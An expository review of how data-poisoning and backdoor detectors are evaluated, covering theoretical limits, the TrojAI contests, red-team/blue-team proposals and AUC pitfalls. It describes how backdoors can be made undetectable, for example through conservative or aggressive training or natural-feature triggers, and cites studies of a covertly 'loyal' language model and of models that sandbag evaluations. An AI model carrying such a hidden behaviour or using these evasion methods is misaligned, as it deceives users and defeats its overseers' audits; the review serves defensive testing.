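Let α be the test's false-alarm rate and let β_i be its *power* against departure i, the probability that it raises an alarm when that departure is present. The departures are orthogonal, which roughly means that they have nothing in common, and K is their size relative to the noise in the sample. For any test whatsoever,

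Σ (β_i − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

The right-hand side does not grow with the number of departures, so a test has a limited total amount of power to divide among them. With α = 0.05 and K = 2, the right-hand side is about 2.55. A test designed for a single known departure of size K would detect it 64% of the time. A test that treated 1,000 departures equally could detect each one at most 10% of the time, not much above its 5% false-alarm rate.

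General-purpose tests are therefore more sensitive to some departures from a distribution than to others, even if their users don't know which. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare a sample with a distribution, is roughly most sensitive to a shift in the median. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which departures their tests detect best and to choose a test according to the departures they expect. In *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (2003), he adds that no adaptive test, meaning one that adjusts itself to the data, is superior overall.

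The theorem applies to a decision about a whole sample, so it does not directly limit detectors that rank examples. It also assumes that the tester knows the clean distribution exactly, which no one does for photographs or web text. More data helps against a departure from the clean distribution of constant size, because K grows with the square root of the sample size, but not if the attacker plants the same number of examples in a larger dataset, because K then shrinks.

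Detection can also be impossible against a stronger attacker, one who controls the training and not just some of the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that such an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model undetectably.

### Triggers that are also natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a backdoor trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and the label is right, so it is unclear why a detector should flag the picture.

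Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make models trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures answer "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that natural counterparts of most planted backdoors are common in models trained on clean data.

These are examples and not a proof of impossibility, but they do show that the word "backdoor" refers partly to how a pattern got into the data. The data alone may not record that. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector must assume something about the attack or the clean data, and they list the assumptions behind existing defences:

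| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate representations | The attacker designs poison whose representations overlap with clean ones |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The attacker uses a different sort of trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | The poison is correctly labelled, so it can help |
| The model can learn well from common features alone | Rare features matter, as they often do in real data |

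The assumption they prefer is that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be how strongly a model favours the given label, on average, for examples with a certain feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working backdoor should have a high strength at some k, because the trigger has no effect on the model when k is zero and changes its output once there is enough poison. If some natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one instead. That makes sense as a definition, but it is less reassuring to a defender, because an attacker's trigger has to work but doesn't have to be the best one available.

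To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models per experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much every training example affected the models' output on every other example. Their detector then searches for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another. They tested it on dirty-label and clean-label attacks in eight settings.

They first checked the assumption, using their knowledge of which examples were poisoned. Feature strength separated poison from clean data with an AUC of at least 0.97 in seven settings, but only 0.609 in the eighth, a dirty-label attack with 5% poison. Even a random half of that dataset contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.993. A real defender, who doesn't know which examples are poisoned, could not have calculated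 the 0.609 and might never have noticed the problem.

The detector's own scores, which don't use that knowledge, had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96. Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in the setting that had failed) and retrained. The new models classified 83–85% of triggered pictures correctly in every setting, compared with 11–76% before, and their accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Some of the good data deleted may be valuable, because Khaddaj and colleagues themselves say that a rare breed of dog is a strong feature.

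### Does effective poison always leave a trace?

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) claims that a successful attack is always detectable. Its test compares a dataset known to be clean with a suspect one. For each possible label of an input, the test calculates a p-value from each dataset. The p-value is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the input fits that label. Each dataset's *prediction set* contains the labels with p-values above a threshold ε. The test flags the input if the two prediction sets share no labels.

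A picture might show a stop sign with a yellow square on it. With the clean data, "stop" might have a p-value of 0.6 and "speed limit" 0.01. With the poisoned data, those p-values might be 0.02 and 0.7. At ε = 0.05, the prediction set from the clean data contains only "stop" and the set from the poisoned data contains only "speed limit", so the test flags the picture.

The proof has two parts. It defines an attack as effective on an input if the target label has a p-value below some limit with the clean data, and is the only label above that limit with the poisoned data. The two prediction sets then cannot overlap at that limit. The second part shows that this would be unusual without an attack. If the datasets are independent and each is *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of its examples is equally probable, the sets fail to overlap with probability at most

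1 − (1 − ε)²

or 9.75% at ε = 0.05.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the attacker computed the poison, which makes it broader than those for spectral methods. But it follows largely from the definition. If a backdoor changes a model's confident answers to triggered inputs, a model without the backdoor will disagree with it on those inputs. To observe the disagreement, the defender needs both a clean dataset and an input on which the attack works. Esfandiari and colleagues had both, since they compared the same training set with and without poison, using 500 triggered and 500 clean held-out pictures.

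A defender who kept a trusted earlier version of a dataset could make a similar comparison. They could also use the suspect training examples as inputs if the trigger appears in them, which it doesn't in a label-only attack.

With the most heavily poisoned version of CIFAR-10, the test missed 1.2% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. On traffic signs with very little poison, it missed 99.5% of triggered pictures, but the attack succeeded only 1.5% of the time, so there was almost no effect to detect. The test was also tried against Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that slightly alters some training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. The attack worked in 35 of 100 trials, and the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false positive rate of 3%.

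The theorem applies only to classifiers with a finite set of labels and to attacks that alter existing examples, so it does not cover free-form answers from a language model. Esfandiari and colleagues also leave open how much clean data the test needs and whether poison could have exactly the same distribution as clean data.

Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, try to detect poisoning without a clean sample of the suspect data. Their detector, DIVA, gives one verdict on a whole dataset. It trains a classifier on the data and measures its accuracy on that same data. A second model then predicts how accurate the classifier would be on clean test data, using statistics such as how much the classes overlap. This model is trained on other datasets, both clean and deliberately poisoned. If the measured accuracy is much higher than the predicted one, DIVA reports poisoning.

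Chang and colleagues call DIVA "fully-agnostic" because they assume that every attacker wants to lower accuracy on clean data. But a backdoor attacker wants to keep that accuracy high. The traffic-sign attack described at the start lowered it by less than one point, so DIVA would have very little to detect.

DIVA was tested only on attacks that corrupt labels in two-class problems. Across ten real datasets, its AUC was 0.76 for the attack used to train it, and 0.78 and 0.60 for two others. The attack with an AUC of 0.60 had failed to reduce accuracy on half of the datasets, and DIVA is not designed to detect failed attacks. DIVA also gave more false alarms on hard datasets. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of clean synthetic datasets of normal difficulty, it flagged 28% of the clean but hard ones.

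These results are consistent with the mixture argument, which assumes that the defender's score is fixed and that the attacker can imitate any clean data. DIVA considers only attacks that reduce accuracy. The exchangeability argument covers only attacks that change the model's answers, and it assumes that the defender has clean data to compare with.

The hat and tennis ball examples show how much the test depends on the clean data. If the trusted dataset has few cats in hats and the suspect one has many, the two models should disagree about a dog in a hat, and the test can flag the picture. If tennis balls mislead both models in the same way, the test can't detect the problem, even though an attacker could still use a tennis ball. A defender with only the suspect dataset can't compare models this way and has to assume something about the attack.

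## How should detectors be tested when the attack is unknown?

If a tester uses only attacks that fit a detector's assumptions, the detector will do well, but the defender will learn nothing about how it performs on other attacks. A good test runs the detector under the conditions a real defender would face. This takes seven steps, and skipping any one of them causes a specific error.

### 1. Choose attack families by mechanism

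Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.95 on each of five attacks that paste a patch onto a picture and change its label, but 0.50 on one clean-label attack and one label-only attack. Its average AUC is 0.82 over the seven attacks but 0.65 over the three families. The first average is higher because five of the seven attacks test the same assumption.

Attacks that look alike can also belong in separate families. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that ran contests in finding backdoored models. Some of its image triggers were small coloured polygons, and others were filters that changed the colours of the whole picture. Images with either kind of trigger were given wrong labels, but many detectors search for a compact patch, which a filter doesn't have. A workable rule is to put two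 attacks in separate families whenever some detector's assumption holds for one and fails for the other.

*TraceGuard* (2026), which covers models trained on pictures and text, takes a similar approach. Its attacks differ in where the poison enters training and in how the planted behaviour appears, so a detector can't succeed by recognising only one kind of trigger.

### 2. Train on the poison to confirm that the attack works

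A detector has not failed if it misses poison that has no effect on the model. The tester should therefore train a model on the poisoned data without any defence and measure the attack success rate. Testing a second model, trained on clean data, shows how often triggered inputs produce wrong outputs without poisoning.

Testing only on attacks that pass a strict cut-off for success can overstate how well a detector works. In one language-model round, the TrojAI organisers included poisoned models only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0. When the organisers later tried these detectors on 12 models with weaker triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Weak triggers mattered less in an earlier question-answering round, where the median fall in AUC was under 0.05.

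Reese and colleagues point out that a weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times. It is therefore better to keep attacks that work only sometimes in the test set and report each attack's success rate beside the detection rate.

### 3. Include datasets with no poison

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) omits this step. It tests a detector of attacks on AI agents' stored memory, using 2,520 sessions that all included an attack. The attack succeeded in 1,919 sessions and failed in 601. The paper acknowledges that the detector therefore separates successful attacks from failed ones, not attacked agents from unattacked ones. The detector's false-alarm rate in ordinary use is unknown.

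To measure false alarms, the tester should run the detector on the same dataset before poisoning, and on other clean datasets with honest labelling mistakes, duplicates and repeated boilerplate. The clean examples in a poisoned dataset are not enough, because many detectors would score them differently if the poison were not there. The TrojAI organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them clean, and false alarms were a persistent problem, partly because some clean models had natural triggers.

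A detector that gives one verdict per dataset needs to be tested on many clean datasets to measure its false-alarm rate. If it raises no false alarms on 20 clean datasets, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### 4. Vary the poisoned fraction and the random seed

A detector tested only on training data that is 10% poisoned may fail when 0.1% is poisoned. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a detector at three poison fractions. They trained a language model to encourage extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The attack worked at every fraction, in 55.5% to 64.5% of test conversations. The detector was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, in a random sample of 100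 from each training set. The intervals in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Poisoned fraction | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Share poisoned (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% (36–92%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% (23–88%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% (6–79%) |

As the poison became rarer, the share of correct flags fell, probably because there was less poison to find rather than because the detector got worse. Each time, the detector gave the top rating to two clean conversations. If the samples matched the mixtures, it also caught between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations each time.

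Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison by adding ordinary conversations, while keeping the model's exposure to poison roughly constant. A full test would also vary the number of poisoned examples while keeping their fraction of the training data constant, because the attack's success may depend on the number, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, while the performance of a detector such as spectral signatures depends on the fraction.

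The random seed determines which examples the attacker poisons and how the network starts training, so the result of a single run might be due to luck. Repeating the whole procedure with several seeds shows how much the result varies, and using the same seeds for every detector makes the comparison fair.

### 5. Hide the list of poisoned examples until scoring

Someone who knows which examples are poisoned can improve a detector without meaning to. They may notice that one network layer separates poisoned examples from clean ones well and choose that layer.

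The TrojAI organisers prevented this by keeping the test models secret. If they had released the models, people could have solved some cases by hand. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, and the US standards institute NIST ran it without a network connection on the hidden models. The teams saw their scores and could submit again, so they might gradually have tuned their detectors to the hidden test set. To check for this, the organisers ran the best detectors on a further holdout set. In the round they checked, test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores, so such tuning had apparently not happened.

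*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes similar rules for a contest to find models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. The searching team did not know which models these were or how the other team had trained them. Anyone who thought they had seen such information had to disclose it. The searching team also could not compare the suspect models with one another, because the contest might have made them artificially similar.

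Poisoned datasets can contain artificial clues to which examples are poisoned. The poisoned pictures may all be at the end of the file, or a script may have saved them with different compression. In text, a language model may have written the poisoned answers while people wrote the clean ones. A detector could pick up any of these differences and appear to have found the attack. To avoid this, the tester should process clean and poisoned examples in the same way and shuffle them.

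Testers should also hide the number of poisoned examples from the detector. If a detector requires an upper limit on that number, it should get the same limit for every attack and for clean data.

### 6. Fix thresholds and settings without seeing the attack

To allow a false positive rate of 1%, the tester runs the detector on clean data, finds the score that 1% of examples exceed, and uses that threshold for every attack. Choosing the threshold after looking at the poisoned scores would give the detector information that no defender has. The clean sample also has to be large, because with 1,000 examples the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

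Whether a detector flags high or low scores is also a setting. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poisoned training data that people offer as a way to improve benchmark scores. One of the filters it tests flags text with high perplexity, but the poisoned text tended to have lower perplexity than the clean text, so the filter's AUCs on three tasks were 0.414, 0.098 and 0.084. Reversing the score would turn 0.084 into 0.916, but only someone who knew which examples were poisoned could tell that it needed reversing. A tester who wants to flag both unusually high and unusually low scores has to choose that before the test and count the false positives at both ends.

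The choice of settings can greatly inflate results. This invented table gives the AUCs of a detector with three possible settings, such as three networks that could supply its features.

| Setting | Dirty-label | Clean-label | Label-only | Input-specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
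| Best setting for each attack | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Setting chosen on the other three families | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Choosing the best setting for each attack gives an average of 0.83, which no defender could achieve without knowing the attack. A defender who had fixed setting A in advance would get 0.68. Even that figure is biased upward if the tester chose A because it had the highest average in this table.

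In the last row, each family in turn is a *held-out family*, which the tester excludes from all design and tuning and uses only for the final test. For the dirty-label column, the tester looks only at the other three families. Setting C has the highest average on those, so the tester chooses C and gets 0.60 on the dirty-label attack, although A would have given 0.95. Repeating this for each family gives an average of 0.59.

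*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a test of this design for a detector of prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. In each of four rounds, the detector was trained on three attack families and ordinary prompts, then tested on the fourth family and new ordinary prompts. It caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false positives. However, the families are named after particular tools and papers, and if two tools write similar prompts, holding one out doesn't make it unfamiliar to the detector.

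Results on unfamiliar attacks can vary more. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), detectors of poisoned pictures performed well on one attack outside their training data, FGSM, but less well on another, C&W, which optimises its changes to each picture more carefully. When TrojAI's organisers ran detectors from three image rounds on one another's models, one team's detectors did well in their own round and poorly in the other two. Another team's later detectors did better on models from other rounds.

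An attack family is no longer held out once someone changes the detector in response to its test results. It can then join the development set, but the next final test needs a new family. Published attacks may not be completely unfamiliar, because the detector's designer may have read about them.

### 7. Publish the whole table before any average

A detector with AUCs of 0.99 and 0.50 on two attack families has the same average as one with 0.75 and 0.74. The first is nearly perfect against one family and no better than chance against the other, while the second is mediocre against both. A defender needs to know which kind they have, especially if they plan to run several detectors together. Averaging also involves an assumption about how likely each attack is, and using equal weights means assuming that every family is equally likely.

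Each figure needs an uncertainty interval. The intervals in the table of rated conversations overlap so much that we can't tell whether the share of correct flags fell. The interval also has to match the claim. An AUC calculated from 50,000 pictures can have a very narrow interval, but if the pictures all come from one poisoned dataset and one trained network, the interval is little help in predicting how well the detector will work on the next dataset. Variation across seeds and datasets is a better guide. The full table should include failures, attack success rates and false-alarm rates on clean datasets.

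### The same attack with different training settings

Even a test with several attack families can miss a detector's weaknesses if it uses only one version of each attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that examine a trained model. They suspected that benchmark designers choose settings that plant a backdoor quickly and reliably, whereas an attacker needs one that works well enough and is hard to find.

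Two of the three detectors tested, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a string of text that makes the model give the wrong answer. The third, a *meta-classifier*, uses simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and the maximum. It learns to recognise backdoors from 100 example models, half of them poisoned. On 70 backdoored models from a TrojAI round, PICCOLO detected 81%, while DBS and the meta-classifier each detected 69%.

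Yan, Mo and colleagues then planted backdoors in text classifiers using three sets of training conditions:

| Training | Poisoned fraction | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (the default) | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

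The learning rate controls how much the model changes at each step. The main experiment used two datasets, one of film reviews and one of hate speech, and three triggers (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure). Testing three detectors on each combination of dataset and trigger gave 18 comparisons. Both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18. The models' accuracy on clean text barely changed.

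These detection rates for other models and a clean-label attack follow a similar pattern. The Llama model classified film reviews, and the RoBERTa models classified hate speech.

| Model and attack | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, word trigger | Meta-classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |
| RoBERTa-Large, sentence trigger | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
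| RoBERTa-Large, sentence trigger | DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large, sentence trigger | Meta-classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Base, clean-label sentence trigger | PICCOLO | 75% | 60% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Base, clean-label sentence trigger | DBS | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Base, clean-label sentence trigger | Meta-classifier | 70% | 70% | 0% |

Conservative and aggressive training hide a backdoor in different ways. Conservative training stops as soon as the trigger works, which leaves the model less confident in its response to the trigger. As a result, PICCOLO or DBS might find the right string and still not flag it as a trigger. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger but not to strings close to it, so a search has little to guide it towards the trigger. It also moves the weights far from those of the models the meta-classifier was trained on.

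In one exception, DBS found rare-word triggers in the hate-speech models regardless of how the models were trained, because a single unusual word is easy to reconstruct. The detection rates cover only backdoored models. Without false-alarm rates, some of the differences between detectors could come from their thresholds, although thresholds would not explain why the same detector does worse when only the training changes. TrojAI's analysis supports the general finding, since many of its detectors still worked on new model architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to changes in the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

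This applies less to detectors that examine training data. An attacker who supplies only data can't train the model aggressively, because the defender sets the learning rate and decides when training stops. Word counts and similar detectors don't train a network on the suspect data, so those settings can't affect them.

A data poisoner can choose what fraction of the data to poison, how strong to make the trigger and how closely the poison resembles ordinary data. A benchmark that uses convenient defaults for all three may make the poison's traces unusually clear. (Yan, Mo and colleagues changed several settings at once, so their results don't show how much the poisoned fraction matters by itself.) The defender's training settings also matter for any detector that relies on a network trained on the suspect data. Such a detector may work with the benchmark's training settings but fail with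 the defender's, so testers should vary these settings too, even though no attacker controls them.

### Contests between attackers and detectors

A benchmark contains attacks chosen before the test. An *adaptive attacker*, who knows which detectors are in use and chooses the attack accordingly, will look for one that the benchmark doesn't contain.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes contests in which a red team poisons the training data and a blue team tries to detect the attack. Forethought is a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI, and it is mainly worried here that someone could make an AI system secretly loyal to them. The red team wins if its model escapes detection and then misbehaves in use. Poison that has no effect can't win, so the contest already includes the second step of the protocol.

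The proposal distinguishes three situations by how well an AI company protects its systems. In Plan A, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the trained model and prevents anyone from replacing it. Plan B omits the data record, and in Plan C the company only audits the model. A data detector is most useful in Plan A, where the blue team knows it has all the data. The note suggests giving about 40% of the research effort to Plan A and 55% to Plan B, partly because companies may not have a complete record in time.

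The contest for Plan A works like this:

1. The blue team sets up good existing data filters and audits, then freezes them.
2. The red team tries to get a harmful attack past them.
3. If it fails, it gets more power. It may insert a large amount of poison at any stage, test attacks repeatedly against the frozen defences, or inspect the model partway through training.
4. Once the red team wins, it freezes its strategy and the blue team improves the defences.
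5. If the blue team can't recover, it gets additional protections, such as records of where data came from or secrecy about how its filters work.

A contest like this can measure how much access to the filter an attacker needs to win. Suppose the red team fails without access but succeeds after testing 50 versions of its poison against the filter. The filter then depends on secrecy, and the company should limit who can query it. A fixed benchmark would give the filter the same score whether or not attackers could query it. The red team may also invent an attack outside the families in the benchmark.

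The proposal is a rough research note without experimental results. The blue team may win the contest only because the red team lacked skill, time or computing power, so the results should state how much of each the red team had. Forethought asks for defences that don't raise false positives, but its steps include no rounds without poison. A blue team that knows there is always an attack can be far more suspicious than a real defender can.

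Freezing the red team's strategy while the blue team improves its defences also risks the overfitting seen in TrojAI. The blue team may learn to stop that one attack but not similar ones. Forethought wants defences that generalise to new attacks, and the fairest way to test for this is to bring in a different red team after the blue team has finished.

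## What does an AUC near chance mean, and what does a high AUC leave out?

Testing a detector on several attack families will produce some AUCs close to 0.5. An AUC near 0.5 can mean that the detector can't find that kind of poison. It can also come from a test with too little poison in it, a detector that finds half of the poison but ranks the rest far too low, or a good detector run on the wrong features.

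### Where a 0.5 can come from

The simplest cause of an AUC near chance is that the attack doesn't leave the trace the detector measures. Neighbour disagreement, for instance, should have an AUC of about 0.5 on most clean-label attacks. Changing the threshold doesn't help in this case, because the TPR equals the FPR at every threshold.

A test with few poisoned examples can't distinguish this from a weak signal. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which they wrote for radiologists comparing ways of making medical images:

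SE = √( [θ(1 − θ) + (n_p − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n_c − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n_p n_c) )

Here θ is the AUC, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. Q₁ is the probability that two random poisoned examples both score above a random clean one, and Q₂ is the probability that one random poisoned example scores above two random clean ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate these by θ/(2 − θ) and 2θ²/(1 + θ). If the detector has no signal, both are exactly 1/3, because each of the three examples is equally likely to have the highest score, or the lowest. With 50 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples and an AUC of 0.5,

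SE = √( (0.25 + 49/12 + 4,999/12) / 250,000 ) ≈ 0.041

About 95% of useless detectors would therefore score between 0.42 and 0.58 on this test. Adding clean data doesn't narrow that range much, since the standard error is still 0.041 with 50,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples matters more. The standard error falls to 0.021 with 200 poisoned examples and rises to 0.091 with 10.

A small test can miss a real difference between two detectors, even when both score the same examples. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, a tester needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases for each detector to have an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.825 from one of 0.900. That calculation assumes a separate sample for each detector, and fewer cases are needed when both score the same examples.

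An AUC of 0.5 can also hide a strong signal. Suppose a detector ranks 25 of 50 poisoned examples above every clean one and the other 25 below every clean one. Half of the pairs of poisoned and clean examples are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5, yet the TPR is 50% at an FPR of 1%. This could happen if one attacker added backdoor examples to a dataset, another added wrong labels, and the detector flagged examples with a high training loss. The defence in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) relies on how easily a network learns backdoor examples, which gives them a low loss. Examples with wrong labels tend to have a high loss, so the two groups would land at opposite ends of the ranking and show up as two clumps in a plot of the scores.

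A smaller share of confident hits affects AUC even less. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studies attempts to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data, which raise the same statistical problem. It describes a hypothetical attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about everyone else. The attack would be a serious privacy breach for those people. The paper gives its AUC as about 0.51, but by the definition of AUC it is closer to 0.501.

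The remaining cause is a sound method run with a wrong setting. Dey and Islam first ran SPECTRE by deleting the 2,728 highest-scoring pictures in the whole dataset, which caught 23.3% of the poison. But SPECTRE fits a separate covariance to each class, so its scores aren't comparable between classes, and 2,372 of the deleted pictures came from outside the class that held nearly all the poison. Deleting the same number inside that class would have caught 80.5%. An AUC that pools such scores across classes can mislead for the same reason. Dey and Islam found the mistake when they audited their own code, and they withdrew the earlier figures.

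### Scores well below 0.5

An AUC of 0.12 is as far from chance as 0.88. Reversing the order of the scores turns an AUC of a into 1 − a, so a very low AUC means the detector separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order.

The hidden-trigger attack described earlier may be a case of this. Spectral signatures usually missed all of its poison, which *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* attributes to a lack of separation between poisoned and clean pictures. But the detector flagged 135 pictures in a class of several hundred, and a random 135 would have included about 15 poisoned ones. Finding none suggests that the poison was near the middle of the class, where this detector's scores are lowest.

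As with the perplexity filter described earlier, a defender can't just reverse the score, because only the tester knows that it needs reversing. The right direction also changes from one attack to another. Dey and Islam used high loss as the suspicion score against a label-only attack and got an AUC of 0.893. Reversing the score to catch poison that the network learns quickly would have lowered that AUC to 0.107. Flagging both the highest and lowest losses produces false positives at each end, and many of the low-loss examples are ordinary, easy pictures.

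Whether an AUC falls above or below 0.5 is sometimes close to an accident. Dey and Islam ran activation clustering within the target class of one attack and got an AUC of 0.903 with the poisoned network's features and 0.122 with features from a network that had never seen the labels. With the second set, k-means split the class into groups of 47.7% and 52.3%, and they conclude that the split is unrelated to the poison. But an unrelated split should give an AUC of about 0.5, so it seems more likely that most of the poison fell in one group and the detector flagged the other. When the groups are so close in size, a slightly different dataset could change which one the detector flags.

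### One detector on three sets of features

Most of these results come from an experiment that Dey and Islam published in October 2026. They wanted to know whether well-known detectors struggle with label-only attacks because of the statistic or because of the features. So they kept the attack, the labels and the detector fixed and changed only the network that supplied the features.

They used the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues on CIFAR-10, changing 1,500 of the 50,000 labels. The trigger is a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, which appears only after training. In the version meant to turn dogs into cats, a ResNet-32 (a small image network) trained on these labels classified 94.7% of dogs with the pattern as cats. The detector was neighbour disagreement with 20 neighbours, and it gave these AUCs:

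| Network that supplied the features | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained on web pictures without labels | 0.967 |
| ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

With 1,500 poisoned examples, the standard error of a chance-level AUC is about 0.008, so an AUC of 0.546 is a real but weak signal. A detector based on class averages scored 0.511 on the same features, which is indistinguishable from chance.

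The last row of the table is a control rather than a defence, because somebody with correct labels wouldn't need a detector. It shows that a ResNet-32 can place similar pictures together, since the same network works almost perfectly after training on correct labels. The damage must therefore come from fitting the wrong labels, which moves the relabelled dogs in among the cats.

Features from an untouched network aren't always better. Activation clustering got much worse with them, since it needs a network that has learned the backdoor. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect. Training a whole network on poisoned data produced a clear boundary between poisoned and clean pictures, but training only the last three layers on top of a fixed network made the two hard to tell apart.

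Dey and Islam acknowledge that their experiment covers only one dataset, one network design, one poisoned fraction and one attack, on four of the 90 possible pairs of classes. They also tried a patch trigger, but drew no conclusions from it because it worked on only 32.4% of pictures, compared with a published 99.9%. This was probably because they put the patch in one corner instead of four. They consider the most important limitation to be that DINOv2 already represents this kind of picture well. It can classify CIFAR-10 with 96.3% accuracy from nearest neighbours alone. On medical scans or satellite pictures, a mislabelled example may not stand out from its neighbours.

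### A higher AUC and a less safe model

A high AUC doesn't measure how deleting suspicious data affects the resulting model, which is what the trainer cares about. Dey and Islam tested this by retraining the network after each detector's deletions.

One of their comparisons involved Confident Learning, a standard method for finding labelling mistakes. It checks each label against the predictions of a classifier that hasn't trained on that example. They compared it with a prototype detector, the class-average version of neighbour disagreement, which here recalculates each average after dropping the most distant 20% of the class. Both used DINOv2 features. On two of the four pairs of classes, Confident Learning had the higher AUC. For the attack on dogs, they then deleted the 2,728 most suspicious pictures according to each detector:

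| Detector | AUC | Average precision | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.0% | 25.7% |

The detector with the lowest AUC produced the safest model by a wide margin. Confident Learning left 2.6 times as much attack success.

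*Average precision*, which papers also call AUPRC, helps explain this. For each poisoned example, one calculates the share of poison among everything ranked at or above it, and average precision is the mean of those shares. A random ranking scores about the poisoned fraction, which is 0.03 here. Average precision gives the most weight to the top of the ranking, which is the only part that a defender deletes. In this experiment, that was the top 5.5%, or 2,728 pictures. The AUC also counts how the poison compares with clean pictures in the other 94.5%, which stay in the training set anyway.

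In an invented example, a dataset contains 100 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples. Detector A gives 80 of the poisoned examples the highest scores and ranks the other 20 randomly among the clean ones. Detector B ranks all 100 just below the 500 highest-scoring clean examples. A has an AUC of 0.90 and B has an AUC of 0.95. A defender who can delete only the 100 highest-scoring examples removes 80 poisoned ones with A and none with B. A defender who can delete 600 removes about 81 with A and all 100 with B.

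Neither detector is better in general, because their ROC curves (TPR plotted against FPR) cross. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* generally defends ROC curves but advises against comparing full AUCs when the curves cross.

A detector with a fairly high AUC can still delete many clean pictures. The loss-based detector had an AUC of 0.893 on the attack that turns trucks into deer, but to catch 90% of that poison, it would also delete 14,382 clean pictures, nearly 30% of the clean data. The prototype detector, with an AUC of 0.996, would delete only 69 clean pictures to catch the same share.

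Ties at the top of the ranking cause a further problem. In the same attack, 396 pictures had the maximum neighbour score, because all 20 of each picture's neighbours carried a different label from it. The score doesn't determine which of them to delete first, so Dey and Islam's ranking listed them in dataset order.

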